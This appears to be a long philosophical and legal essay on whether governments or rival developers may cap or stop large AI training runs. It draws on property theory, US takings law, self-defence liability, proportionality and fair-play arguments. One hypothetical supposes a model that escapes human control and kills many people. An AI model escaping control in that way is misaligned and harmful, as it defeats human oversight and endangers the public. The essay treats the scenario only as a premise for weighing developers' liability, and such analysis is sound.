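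Nozick kept a weaker form of Locke's condition, under which an acquisition must not leave others worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned. Someone who came to own the only waterhole in a desert could not charge whatever he liked. But a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it leaves nobody worse off. Most chip owners are more like the researcher. If a developer has committed an injustice, such as unlawfully copying books for training data, Nozick's theory would entitle those it wronged to redress but would not give anyone else authority over its chips.

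Secure ownership also encourages investment. Suppose a company can build a data centre for $3.1 billion that will earn $1 billion a year for five years, ignoring interest. If investors see a 20% chance at the start of each year that the government will seize the site without payment, its expected earnings fall from $5 billion to about $2.7 billion, and nobody builds it. Hospitals and laboratories that would have rented its chips lose too. Supporters of a cap can reply that a limit known in advance, on one use, would deter investors far less than seizure. They also want less money to go into the largest training runs, so they intend some of the lost investment. Their difficulty is discouraging those runs without also discouraging useful computing.

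Finally, the owner can argue that having only one owner is dangerous. Milton Friedman observed in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that if the government owned everything, a critic of it would have to persuade a state factory to sell him paper. A government that owned all the chips could similarly deny computing time to a newspaper or an opposition party. Furendal accepts that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership if the state were not democratic.

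This last argument is strong against nationalising compute but much weaker against a cap, which would leave the chips with many competing owners. It does apply to a cap if officials can grant exemptions as they please.

### "Right to compute" laws

Some American legislators have tried to strengthen the owner's position by statute. The first such law, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), treats owning and using computing tools as part of the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution. Under the Act, any government restriction on using privately owned compute for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." The state must therefore show that it needs the restriction to achieve an aim of the highest importance, and it must restrict no more than that aim requires. NetChoice's *New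 Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), a technology trade group's testimony on a similar bill, calls this strict scrutiny, the test that American courts apply to laws limiting fundamental rights.

Preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest. The Act's list of examples, which includes fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, is not exhaustive. A state would have more trouble showing that a cap was necessary and narrow. It would need evidence that training runs above the cap are dangerous and that a lighter measure, such as compulsory testing, would not be enough. Advocates of caps admit that nobody knows how much compute makes a run dangerous, and a fixed cap would also catch harmless models. A threshold that triggered tests would have a better chance in court.

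But the Act restrains only state and local government in Montana, so a cap enacted by Congress would still apply there. A later Montana legislature could also repeal the Act. Or the state might argue that a large training run no longer serves "lawful purposes" once the state bans it, though a court would probably reject this reading because it would exempt every ban from the Act.

Supporters of these laws oppose compute limits on principle. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, argue that governments should regulate harmful conduct, not computing capacity. They object even to thresholds aimed only at the largest developers, because they think each one makes a lower threshold easier to introduce later, until a family needs approval for a powerful home server. Their principle works well for fraud, where the police can act after the first victims complain, but badly when the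 first harmful act may itself be a catastrophe.

As of late 2026, no other state is known to have followed Montana. New Hampshire's House unanimously approved a bill, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), but Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) says it went to interim study and did not become law. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* reports that a similar measure in Idaho failed in committee. South Carolina's bill went to committee in early 2026, according to the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026).

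The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would restrain state agencies and local governments but not the legislature, which could still pass a cap. A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*), but the full House had not passed it by August. National Law Review's *Ohio Lame Duck Legislative Update* (2026) notes that any bill not enacted by 31 December will lapse. More attempts are likely because ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) offers legislators in every state a model bill based on Montana's.

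### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. If the army seized a data centre, the owner would be entitled to payment. Limits on use are harder to judge. Since 1922, the Supreme Court has held that a regulation that goes too far is a taking, but it has never defined exactly what counts as too far.

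To see how the law might treat a cap, suppose a company builds a $3.1 billion site for training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, and Congress then caps runs at 10²⁵. The cap leaves other developers with spare chips too, so chip rents collapse and much of the site sits idle.

*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) favours the government. Cedar rust is a fungus that does little harm to red cedars but ruins the apples on nearby trees. Virginia ordered owners to cut down infected cedars that grew close to orchards. The owners in the case received $100 towards the cost of felling and could keep the wood, but they got nothing for the value of the living trees. The Supreme Court upheld the order, even though the owners had done nothing wrong. It reasoned that the state had to choose between the cedars and the apples, and that it could save the apples because they mattered far more to Virginia's economy.

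Congress could argue that it faces a similar choice and that a cap is gentler because it leaves the chips intact. The company would answer that an infected cedar spreads disease even if its owner does nothing with it, while an idle chip endangers nobody. Growers could also see the damage the fungus did to their apples, whereas the danger from a large training run is predicted rather than observed.

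Courts would probably rely more on *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above the station, and the Supreme Court held that the city owed no compensation. The Court considered the rule's economic effect on the owner, how far the rule upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action.

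To assess economic effect, a court would compare the company's loss with the value of the whole site. The company could not treat large training runs as a separate piece of property and claim to have lost all of it. If the site's value fell to $1.2 billion, the loss would be about 60%, which is severe, but owners have lost more without payment. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a brickyard owner received nothing for a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that he said had cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000.

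In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a rule which destroys all the economic value of land normally requires compensation. But it suggested that owners of movable goods, which include chips, should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. A temporary cap would not automatically entitle the company to payment either, because in 2002 the Court refused to treat a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe as a taking in itself. The company could fairly object that land keeps its value for 32 months, while chips lose much of theirs as newer ones come out.

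A company's expectations would depend on when it bought the chips. A company that bought them in 2021 could hardly have foreseen a cap, while one that bought them in late 2026 knew that a bill was before Congress. The later buyer could still reply that a bill is not a law and that the government had encouraged it to build, since President Trump issued an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centres.

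The character of the action would favour the government if the cap were a general rule against a dangerous use, but would favour the company if officials took over the chips to train their own model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required payment when the government claimed part of raisin growers' crops, because the government was taking the goods themselves.

The owner of the idle data centre would therefore probably lose, although courts decide such cases one at a time and their results are hard to predict. Its claim would be strongest if it had bought the chips before anyone proposed a cap and the cap then wiped out nearly all their value. Even if it won, it would receive money rather than a right to carry out the training run, because the Fifth Amendment lets the government take property for public use if it pays.

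### An owner whose title nobody disputes

Honoré's list also includes a duty not to use the thing in ways that harm others. Nozick accepted the same limit, writing that owning a knife lets him leave it where he likes, but not in someone else's chest. Even the theory most favourable to the developer thus leaves room for others to object to how the chips are used.

Owning the chips does not weaken the objection of people whom a training run endangers. Suppose a company designs and makes its own chips, runs them on its own land with its own power, has never taken a subsidy, and has paid for all its training data. If its next training run had a 10% chance of killing millions of people, the people at risk would have as much reason to stop it as if taxpayers had paid for half the chips. Now suppose that all the citizens of a country own the same chips and vote for the same run. Foreigners in danger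 would have just as strong an objection. If the run were harmless, neither the people in the first case nor the foreigners in the second could use the danger as a reason to interfere.

When nobody else is at risk, owning the chips settles who may decide how they are used. The owner may then train a model for a foolish reason or for no reason at all, and anyone who wants to limit that choice must justify the limit.

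The refusing developer will say that its critics have not justified a limit. Owners must not use their property to harm people, but a large training run is not harmful merely because it is large, whereas the orchard owners in Virginia could point to damaged apples. Those who want to enforce a cap have to argue that exposing people to a risk can be enough to justify one, even while experts disagree about how large the risk is.

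## When does the risk a developer creates entitle others to stop it?

People may stop a developer whose training run endangers them, even if the developer intends no harm and breaks no law. But the intervention must reduce the danger enough to justify the harm it causes, and there must be no milder measure that would work nearly as well. Philosophers worked out these conditions by thinking about individual self-defence. Interrupting a training run does far less harm than killing an attacker, so it should be easier to justify. But a large training run may not be as plainly dangerous as an attacker with a knife.

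### Two ways to justify harming someone

If a man attacks his neighbour with a knife and she breaks his arm to save her life, he has no complaint against her, she owes him no compensation, and he may not fight back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Self-Defense* (2021) calls him liable to the harm, meaning that he lost his right against it through his own conduct. Being liable does not mean he deserves to suffer, so breaking his arm would be pointless if she could safely leave by an open door.

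Suppose an engineer diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one workman. The workman did nothing to lose his right to life, so if the engineer acts rightly, it is because one death is a lesser evil than five. Since the workman keeps his right, the good has to be much larger than the harm, and many people think someone owes his family compensation.

A developer's liability affects how far others may go in restraining it and who pays. A liable developer bears the cost of a stopped training run. Others may sometimes stop a developer that is not liable, but only for a much larger gain in safety, and they owe it some compensation for its losses.

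### Is a sincere developer liable?

Suppose a company is about to start a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It has carefully tested its smaller models and paid outside reviewers to look for faults, and it sincerely believes the run is safe. But the finished model would escape human control and kill a great many people.

Kimberly Ferzan, a legal philosopher, argues that people are liable only for threats they are to blame for. On her view, the company is not liable, because it acted reasonably on the evidence it had. But a company that sincerely believed its run was safe only because it had ignored its own engineers' warnings would be to blame.

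Judith Jarvis Thomson took almost the opposite position, holding that anyone about to violate another person's right not to be killed has no right against the force needed to prevent it, whatever they knew or intended. On this view, the company's care makes no difference. But the view also applies to a man who has been blown down a well by the wind and will crush the person at the bottom. Thomson's critics object that he violates no one's rights, any more than a falling stone would, because he has no control over his fall.

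*The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan 2005) defends a position between these two, on which people can be liable for a threat they are morally responsible for, even when they are not to blame. In its main example, a careful driver in a well-maintained car loses control through bad luck and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan considers the driver liable because he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a small risk to others. By contrast, if a villain has secretly wired a man's phone to a bomb, the man is not liable when he makes a call, because he could not have foreseen the explosion.

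The company resembles the driver. In 2023 the heads of several leading developers signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so the company can hardly claim that nobody foresaw any danger. A good motive would not protect it either. McMahan sees no principled way to excuse an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident without also excusing someone who loses control while driving a sick dog to the vet.

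Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, agrees that the driver can be liable but not that he is liable to be killed. On Bazargan's account, someone who is 10% responsible for a threat is liable to at most 10% of the harm it would do. The pedestrian may still kill the driver if nothing else will save her, but then part of the justification is that his death is a lesser evil than hers.

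This limit would rarely protect the company from having its run stopped. A company only 1% responsible for a disaster that would kill 8 billion people would be liable to harm as bad as 80 million deaths. The limit matters more for the company's staff. A technician who maintains the cooling system has very little responsibility for the run, so enforcers who injured her would have to justify most of the injury as a lesser evil.

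The company may object that it met all its moral obligations. Bazargan answers with the case of an injured walker who breaks a window to get into an empty cabin and bandage his wounds. The walker does nothing wrong, but he still owes the owner for the window, because it would be more unfair to make the owner pay. The company could point out that the owner would have had no right to keep the walker out. Bazargan replies that the walker's act really was permissible, while the driver's only seemed permissible on the evidence.

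All this assumes that the run would in fact kill people. If the run is harmless, the careful company threatens nobody, and neither Thomson nor McMahan gives a reason to hold the company liable. Those who stopped it would have harmed an innocent party, perhaps with a good excuse. Enforcers cannot tell whether a run would kill people, so they need a principle based on the probability of harm.

Peter Vallentyne, in *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing* and the paper it introduces, holds that people may use force even against someone who threatens them blamelessly, provided that the force lowers the expected harm to them, no gentler option would lower it as much, and the harm to the target is proportionate. Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability, so a 30% chance of ten units and a 70% chance of five come to 6.5 units.

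Vallentyne holds that how much force is proportionate depends on the target's responsibility. Suppose a training run would impose 10 units of expected harm on the public. Stopping it would harm the developer by 10 units and remove the danger, while compulsory testing would harm the developer by 2 units and leave the public facing 1. If the developer could not have known that it was endangering anyone, Vallentyne would allow at most 2 units of harm to it, because testing produces the least total harm. If it was fully responsible for the risk, he would allow up to 12, so the public could stop the run.

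He admits he has no compelling argument for this exact formula. A bigger problem in applying it to AI is that it uses objective probabilities, which exist whether or not anyone knows them. Enforcers have only estimates, and two enforcers with different estimates will reach different verdicts on the same training run.

Lang, in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, thinks philosophers make too much of the attacker's liability. He puts more weight on the fact that the defender has done nothing to lose her own protection. This suits AI, because it is much clearer that the people at risk are innocent than that a sincere developer is responsible.

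Many of the catastrophes people fear would also involve somebody else, such as a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus. McMahan argues that a person can be responsible for harm that someone else chooses to do. An official whose dishonest legal advice made torture possible is liable even though he tortured nobody, but a murderer's mother is not liable for having had a child. A developer that sold a model after its own tests showed that it could help people build weapons would be much more like the official than the mother.

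### Forbid a risk, or allow it and compensate?

Everyone imposes some risk on others by driving, lighting fires or keeping dogs, so a rule against all risk would forbid almost everything. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked how small a risk has to be before it stops violating anyone's rights, and he found no principled answer. On a strict theory of rights, stealing a penny is a violation. Imposing a one-in-a-million chance of death on someone is worse than taking a penny from them, so it ought to be a violation too.

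Nozick considered letting people take risks with others as long as they pay for any damage, but he saw two problems with this as a general rule. It lets the risk-taker keep most of the gain from a bargain that the victim might have refused or charged more for. It also leaves people afraid, including the many who are not harmed and so receive no compensation.

Compensating victims afterwards is impossible if a catastrophe kills everyone, because nobody would be left to collect. It also fails for smaller disasters. At $10 million per death, slightly less than US regulators usually assume, a disaster that killed 10 million people would cost $100 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to guard against harm beyond what would bankrupt it.

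AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes a partial remedy. Weil, a law professor, would let people sue AI companies over disasters that were nearly catastrophic, with damages that reflect how much worse they might have been. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* also calls for AI companies to pay for the harm they cause. It explains that under current American law, victims have to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution. Such rules could make developers more careful. But Weil's proposal depends on a smaller disaster happening first, and a developer that sincerely expects no disasters will not change its plans for fear of damages.

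A developer could instead pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk. At the same value per life, a 1% chance of death would cost it $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for 8 billion people. A one-in-a-million chance would cost $10 per person, or $80 billion, which a very rich company might be able to pay. Compensation is therefore an alternative to a cap only when the risk is tiny.

Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. If they stop a man with epilepsy from driving, they should compensate him, because driving is an ordinary part of life and losing it puts him at a real disadvantage. Nozick did not extend this to people who play Russian roulette on others or to a manufacturer with an unusually dangerous process. Very few organisations train the largest models, so a developer under a cap looks more like the manufacturer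 than the driver. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that Nozick's larger case for a minimal state fails at every step, but Nozick's view of compensation does not depend on that case.

### Necessity and imminence

Necessity requires that no less harmful means would avert the danger. It depends on each option's chance of success as well as its harm. Killing an attacker may be necessary if it gives the victim a 90% chance of survival and breaking the attacker's arm gives only 10%, but it probably isn't necessary if breaking his arm gives 70%.

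Enforcers have to compare a cap with testing, licensing and better security. Suppose compulsory testing would lower a 1% risk to 0.85%, and a cap would lower it to 0.8%. Only the additional reduction of 0.05 percentage points can justify the extra harm the cap does compared with testing.

Enforcers also cannot justify force by a necessity they created themselves. A victim who throws away his stun gun so that he can shoot his attacker has a poor claim that he had to shoot. The philosopher Jonas Haeg argues that earlier choices like this count against a defender when the person posing the threat is blameless, as a sincere developer may be. A government that had refused to pay for testing would likewise have a poor claim that a compute cap was its only remaining option.

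Traditional rules of self-defence also require that an attack be imminent, and international law has a similar requirement. A catastrophe caused by a model that does not exist yet is not imminent. Vallentyne sees no difference in principle between someone who is 90% likely to attack in two minutes and someone who is 90% likely to attack in two years. He thinks a longer wait matters only because it usually gives people time to find a gentler solution. He accepts that even a 1% chance of harm ten years from now could justify some force, and he concedes that his view conflicts with common sense.

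Supporters of a cap want to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controlling it afterwards would be much harder. The developer can reasonably reply that over ten years it may change its plans, and researchers may learn how to make such models safe. Both possibilities lower the probability of harm. McMahan leaves open whether someone who merely intends a future killing is already liable, and admits that he does not know where to draw a principled line.

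### A worked test of proportionality

Proportionality requires that the harm done by restraint not be excessive compared with the harm it averts. Philosophers apply it more strictly to harm that falls on people who are not liable. A victim may do more harm to a culpable attacker than he threatened to do to her, but harming a bystander is justified only if the good achieved is several times as large as the harm. Stopping a training run can affect both kinds of people. The developer loses money, and patients may lose a treatment that its model would have helped to discover.

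Enforcers may weigh against these losses only the reduction in risk that restraint achieves. Suppose several developers together create a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. Stopping one of them would lower the chance to 0.8%, because the others would continue. Enforcers may therefore count a reduction of 16 million expected deaths, not the 80 million expected from the full 1% risk.

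The example also assumes that stopping this developer delays medical research enough to cause 100,000 deaths. That number is invented, so the table also shows the result for one million deaths. Each row assumes that stopping the developer removes a fifth of the risk.

| Chance of catastrophe | Chance after stopping one developer | Expected deaths averted | Averted per life lost, if restraint costs 100,000 lives | Averted per life lost, if restraint costs 1 million lives |
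|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 16 million | 160 | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.08% | 1.6 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00008% | 1,600 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |

Many people would sacrifice one life to save five in the trolley case. If restraint must likewise save at least five lives for each one lost, it easily meets that standard when the risk is 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000, it meets the standard if it causes 100,000 deaths but not if it causes a million. At one in a million, it does far more harm than good. If restraint causes 100,000 deaths, it meets the standard only when the total risk is at least about 1 in 3,200.

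The developer's own losses matter only near the bottom of the table. Suppose it loses $5 billion, which equals 500 deaths at $10 million per life. That loss is trivial compared with 16 million expected deaths, but it matters when the risk is one in a million and 1,600 deaths are expected. Restraint would then avert about three times as much harm as it caused, assuming patients lost nothing. That could be enough to justify restraining a liable developer, but it falls short of the five-to-one ratio required if the developer is not liable. The dispute about sincere developers therefore matters most when the risk is small.

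The reduction in risk from limiting a developer's compute is the figure enforcers are least able to measure. If a rival hired the developer's staff and carried out the same training run, the limit would not reduce the risk, and if the rival was more reckless, the limit would increase it. Whether limits would lower the risk in practice is an empirical question.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

The table counts only people alive today. Some philosophers would also count everyone who might live later. If extinction prevented 10 million billion future lives, cutting a one-in-a-billion extinction risk by a fifth would save 2 million lives in expectation, and a great deal of force would look proportionate.

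People who judge risks by expected deaths can point out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and that governments regulate products that kill far fewer. Small risks also accumulate. A thousand independent one-in-a-million risks amount to a combined risk of nearly 1 in 1,000.

These sums are still a poor basis for force. A regulator who limits a poisonous chemical can usually count its victims, but nobody can tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion when the event has never happened. Restraint might also raise the danger by one in a million, for instance by causing a conflict between states, and no evidence shows which effect is larger. The same reasoning would let anyone who can imagine a catastrophe stop almost anyone else, such as a biologist whose ordinary experiment has a minute chance of starting a plague.

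In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred raise a related doubt about a proposal to let AI accidents happen so that a frightened public will support a ban. They question whether it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for a goal that may never be achieved or may prove unnecessary. Their doubt concerns harm to bystanders, so in the worked example it applies more to the patients than to the developer.

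### The developer's replies

A developer can reply that the risk is speculative, because estimates of it rest on judgement. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct? (2026)* argues that this uncertainty counts against developers, because the evidence that general intelligence is benign is much weaker than people suppose. It starts from the precautionary principle because the possible harms are existential.

Precaution does not settle whether others may stop the developer, because a ban has unknown dangers too. Averaging the experts' estimates does not help much. If half say 1 in 100 and half say one in a million, the average is about 1 in 200, which is half the first estimate but about 5,000 times the second. The developer therefore has a strong objection to severe or permanent restraint based on the views of the most worried experts. Its objection to a short pause for gathering evidence is weaker, especially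 if it holds the models and records that outsiders would need to examine.

The developer can also argue that AI will save lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die anyway if nothing changes. If people have 40 years left on average and success would give them 1,400, even a 3% chance of success is worth an expected 42 years.

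This reasoning could overturn the result of the worked example. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, a year's delay would allow almost four times as many deaths as the 16 million that restraint is expected to avert. But stopping one developer would not delay AI by a year if others went on. If the developer assumes that rivals would replace it when it counts the risks, it has to assume the same when it counts the benefits.

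In *Bostrom's Footnote 21 seems innocuous*, an online exchange about the paper, a critic calls it a list of justifications for people who would kill 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the rest. A respondent answers that Bostrom's simplest model shows only that launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk up to about 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable, partly because the model ignores who gains and who loses. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish actors would accept even more. A developer is therefore a poor judge of when the gamble is worth taking.

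Developers may add that someone less careful would otherwise do the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a villain who holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water. A hundred litres are enough to drown her, so no single helper makes a difference. It still seems that she may use force against one of them if she must to escape. Likewise, a developer does not avoid liability by being replaceable. Its reply does weaken the case for stopping it alone, because that might achieve nothing, but is much less effective against a limit on all developers at once.

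People also live with many risks they were never asked about, such as traffic. The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that careful drivers keep their full right not to be harmed, because the practice of careful driving benefits people enough to justify its risks. A developer could make the same argument about careful training. Bazargan suspects that this social benefit is also why American courts do not make faultless drivers pay for accidents, although they make even careful people pay for accidents with venomous snakes or volatile cargo.

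Drivers endanger each other more or less equally, but most of the people an AI developer endangers pose no such danger to it. Drivers also have to obey speed limits and pass tests, because legislatures decided which risks to allow on the road. If AI is like driving, the public may decide which risks to allow there too, and could choose a cap on training compute. The law already forbids some risks before anyone gets hurt. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen* mentions American laws against reckless endangerment and public nuisance, but adds that the bar for bringing a case seems quite high.

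### The argument from consent

Patients choose surgery for themselves, and a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would wrong her even if the odds were good. In Bostrom's comparison of developing superintelligence to surgery, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström would be an unwilling patient. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, says he believes the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65, and he calls the case for speeding it up abhorrent in present circumstances. Billions of others have not agreed to the risk either, and a company has no authority to accept it for them.

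Bazargan similarly distinguishes between risking one's own life and risking other people's. When a driver passes through a remote village where cars rarely come, villagers out for a walk share no responsibility for the danger. A farmer who never uses AI is in much the same position.

However, requiring consent from every person at risk would forbid far too much. If any one of 8 billion people could veto a risk, nobody could open an airport. People who are dying of diseases that AI might cure have not consented to a cap either. Supporters of a cap can answer that it doesn't give anyone a disease, while a catastrophe would kill healthy people. That answer depends on the common but disputed view that causing harm is worse than preventing a rescue. A more workable rule would require a company to get approval from a body answerable to the people at risk before taking any very large risk.

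Some people would welcome the risk, perhaps because they are old or ill. The philosopher Jonathan Parry argues that defenders should not count the benefit of protecting people who refuse it. If a quarter of the world's population wanted the run to go ahead, defenders would count only 12 million of the 16 million expected deaths in the worked example. The other three-quarters would keep their full claim to protection.

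*In Defense of No One* (Bowen and Goodrich 2025) argues that an act can make someone liable even if it wrongs nobody, as long as it is impermissible all things considered. On this view, even unanimous consent would not automatically protect the developer.

If a training run is dangerous enough, others may stop it without the developer's consent, just as a victim may defend herself without her attacker's consent. If the danger is too small to justify force, those who want to cap training compute need some other reason to impose a limit the developer hasn't agreed to.

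## Does an agreement among others bind a developer that never joined it?

An agreement to cap training compute does not, by itself, bind a developer that never joined it. The developer may owe the members something if it profits from their restraint, and the members may refuse to deal with it, but the agreement gives them no general right to force it to stop. This matters most when enforcers cannot show that a training run is dangerous enough to justify force, because then they have little but the agreement to rely on.

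### The incentive to stay out

In the table, two hypothetical developers of equal strength, A and B, each decide whether to keep to a cap on training compute. The scores show how good each outcome is for each developer. If both keep to the cap, they share a safer world. If neither does, they face larger risks and neither gets ahead. If only one does, the other takes the lead.

| | B keeps to the cap | B exceeds the cap |
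|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the cap** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A exceeds the cap** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by exceeding the cap (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both exceed it and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept to the cap. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies, which might all be safer if they slowed down together but could each lose their business by slowing down alone.

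A penalty of more than 1 point for exceeding the cap makes keeping to it the better choice, whatever the other developer does. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, A scores 2.5 by exceeding the cap and 3 by keeping to it if B keeps to it, or 0.5 and 1 if B exceeds it. If enforcers catch only a quarter of breaches, the penalty has to be above 4.

Two developers that accept these scores have a reason to vote for the penalty, because it moves each from 2 to 3. But a developer may score the outcomes differently. If B thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely and expects to win an open race, it may value that race at 4 and a shared cap at 3. The penalty would then leave B worse off than if nobody had proposed a cap, and enforcers could not claim to be acting in B's interest.

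The members of an agreement can also threaten to drop their own caps if anyone breaks away. This isn't coercion, since nobody has a right to a competitor's restraint. Under this threat, a developer that breaks away gains one point in the first year and loses one in every later year, so it does better to comply if it values each year at least half as much as the year before. The threat is much weaker if a single year's lead decides the race, and carrying it out puts everyone back in danger.

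*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about states racing to build superintelligence, disputes that a state gains anything by breaking away. It calls the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so. In the table, breaking away alone would then be worth less than 3, perhaps 2.5, because it might lead to war or a loss of control. A would do best to keep to the cap if it thought B at least two-thirds likely to do the same. The paper concludes that a treaty would probably need little enforcement if political leaders understood the danger. That may be right about leaders who share the paper's view of the danger, but a developer that refuses to join often doesn't share it.

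### Fair play

The members of an agreement may feel cheated by a developer that stays out, even if it has promised nothing. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play in 1964. On his account, a person owes this duty only if the enterprise is just, its benefits depend on nearly everyone's cooperation, and the person has accepted those benefits.

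Hart's principle seems to apply to a sixth company that stays out of a pact between five, since it gains both safety and a competitive advantage while only the five give up profits. The principle also helps answer the earlier question of why a fourth developer should stop when three others have used up most of the risk people will tolerate. The three can ask the fourth to limit its training only if they now limit their own. For the same reason, a government or campaigner that has given up nothing cannot complain on its own behalf that the developer is treating it unfairly.

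Robert Nozick rejected the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system, and each of them spends a day playing records and telling stories over it. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came, even if you had enjoyed listening, because you might prefer to spend the day on something else and you never agreed to the scheme. Similarly, he argued, people cannot throw books into your house and then demand payment. By the same reasoning, five companies cannot slow down and then demand that a sixth, which never agreed to do so, slow down too.

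A. John Simmons, a political philosopher, replied in 1979 that receiving a benefit differs from accepting it. A man who refuses to help his neighbours dig a well but secretly draws water from it has accepted the benefit and is a free rider. The holdout does not accept safety from a catastrophe in this way, because it has that safety whether it wants it or not. The commercial benefit is more like the well water, since the holdout may go after customers who are tired of waiting for the members' next models, knowing that the pact created the opportunity. But the customers, unlike the water, never belonged to the members. If five shops agree to close on Sundays, few people would say that a sixth must close too because it has gained their Sunday customers.

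George Klosko offers a better answer to Nozick. Some benefits, such as national defence, are so important that we can presume everyone wants them. On Klosko's view, people must do their fair share to provide these benefits even if they never accepted them, provided that the benefits are worth the burden and the burden is shared fairly. Safety from a catastrophe surely belongs in this group, unlike a neighbourhood radio show. The holdout can still reply that it wants safety as much as anyone but doubts that the cap provides it. The dispute is then about whether the cap lowers the risk enough to justify the burden it imposes.

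Another explanation, from Garrett Cullity, is that free riders claim a privilege for themselves that they would not allow to everyone. This describes a developer that wants its rivals to stay under a cap that it exceeds itself, but not one that opposes every cap and would be content for the others to drop theirs. Only the first developer is exploiting the members, even if both plan the same training run.

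The terms of the pact matter too. Suppose five companies have trained models with 10²⁷ FLOP, and they agree that no future run may exceed 10²⁶. A sixth company has never exceeded 10²⁵. The five could keep selling their larger models while the pact stopped the sixth from training one as large, so the sixth can reject the pact as unfair without being a free rider. The five would have a much better claim if they withdrew their largest models or let the sixth train one to match.

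Others are also not always entitled to enforce a duty of fair play. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch wrongs the friend, but the friend may not drag him to the restaurant. Fair play most easily justifies excluding the holdout from benefits the members control, such as their shared safety research. It might justify asking the holdout to contribute a fair share of the members' costs, but seizing its chips would go far beyond that.

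### The unilateralist's curse

A developer that stays out of the agreement is trusting its own judgement over that of its peers. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is risky even when everyone means well. If each member of a group can take a step that affects all the others, and each acts on its own estimate of the step's value, the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

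Suppose a training run would do one unit of net harm. Five developers each estimate its value, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A developer goes ahead by mistake if its estimate is more than one unit too high, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. With ten developers, this rises to 82%.

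None of this requires greed or a bias towards optimism. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that auctions work in a similar way. The winner may well have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

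Developers can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, or by requiring a higher estimate before they go ahead. In one version of the model, a developer should go ahead when its estimate is above zero if it is the only one that can act, above 0.54 if two can, and above 1 if four can. Developers can also decide by majority vote, in which case the five in the example would approve the harmful run only about 3% of the time. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California drew up safety guidelines.

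Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such situations should become less willing to act alone. The principle is advice to a conscientious developer and does not give the developer's peers authority over it. But a developer that ignores this advice will find it harder to claim that it took every reasonable care, which affects how much responsibility it bears if others have to stop it.

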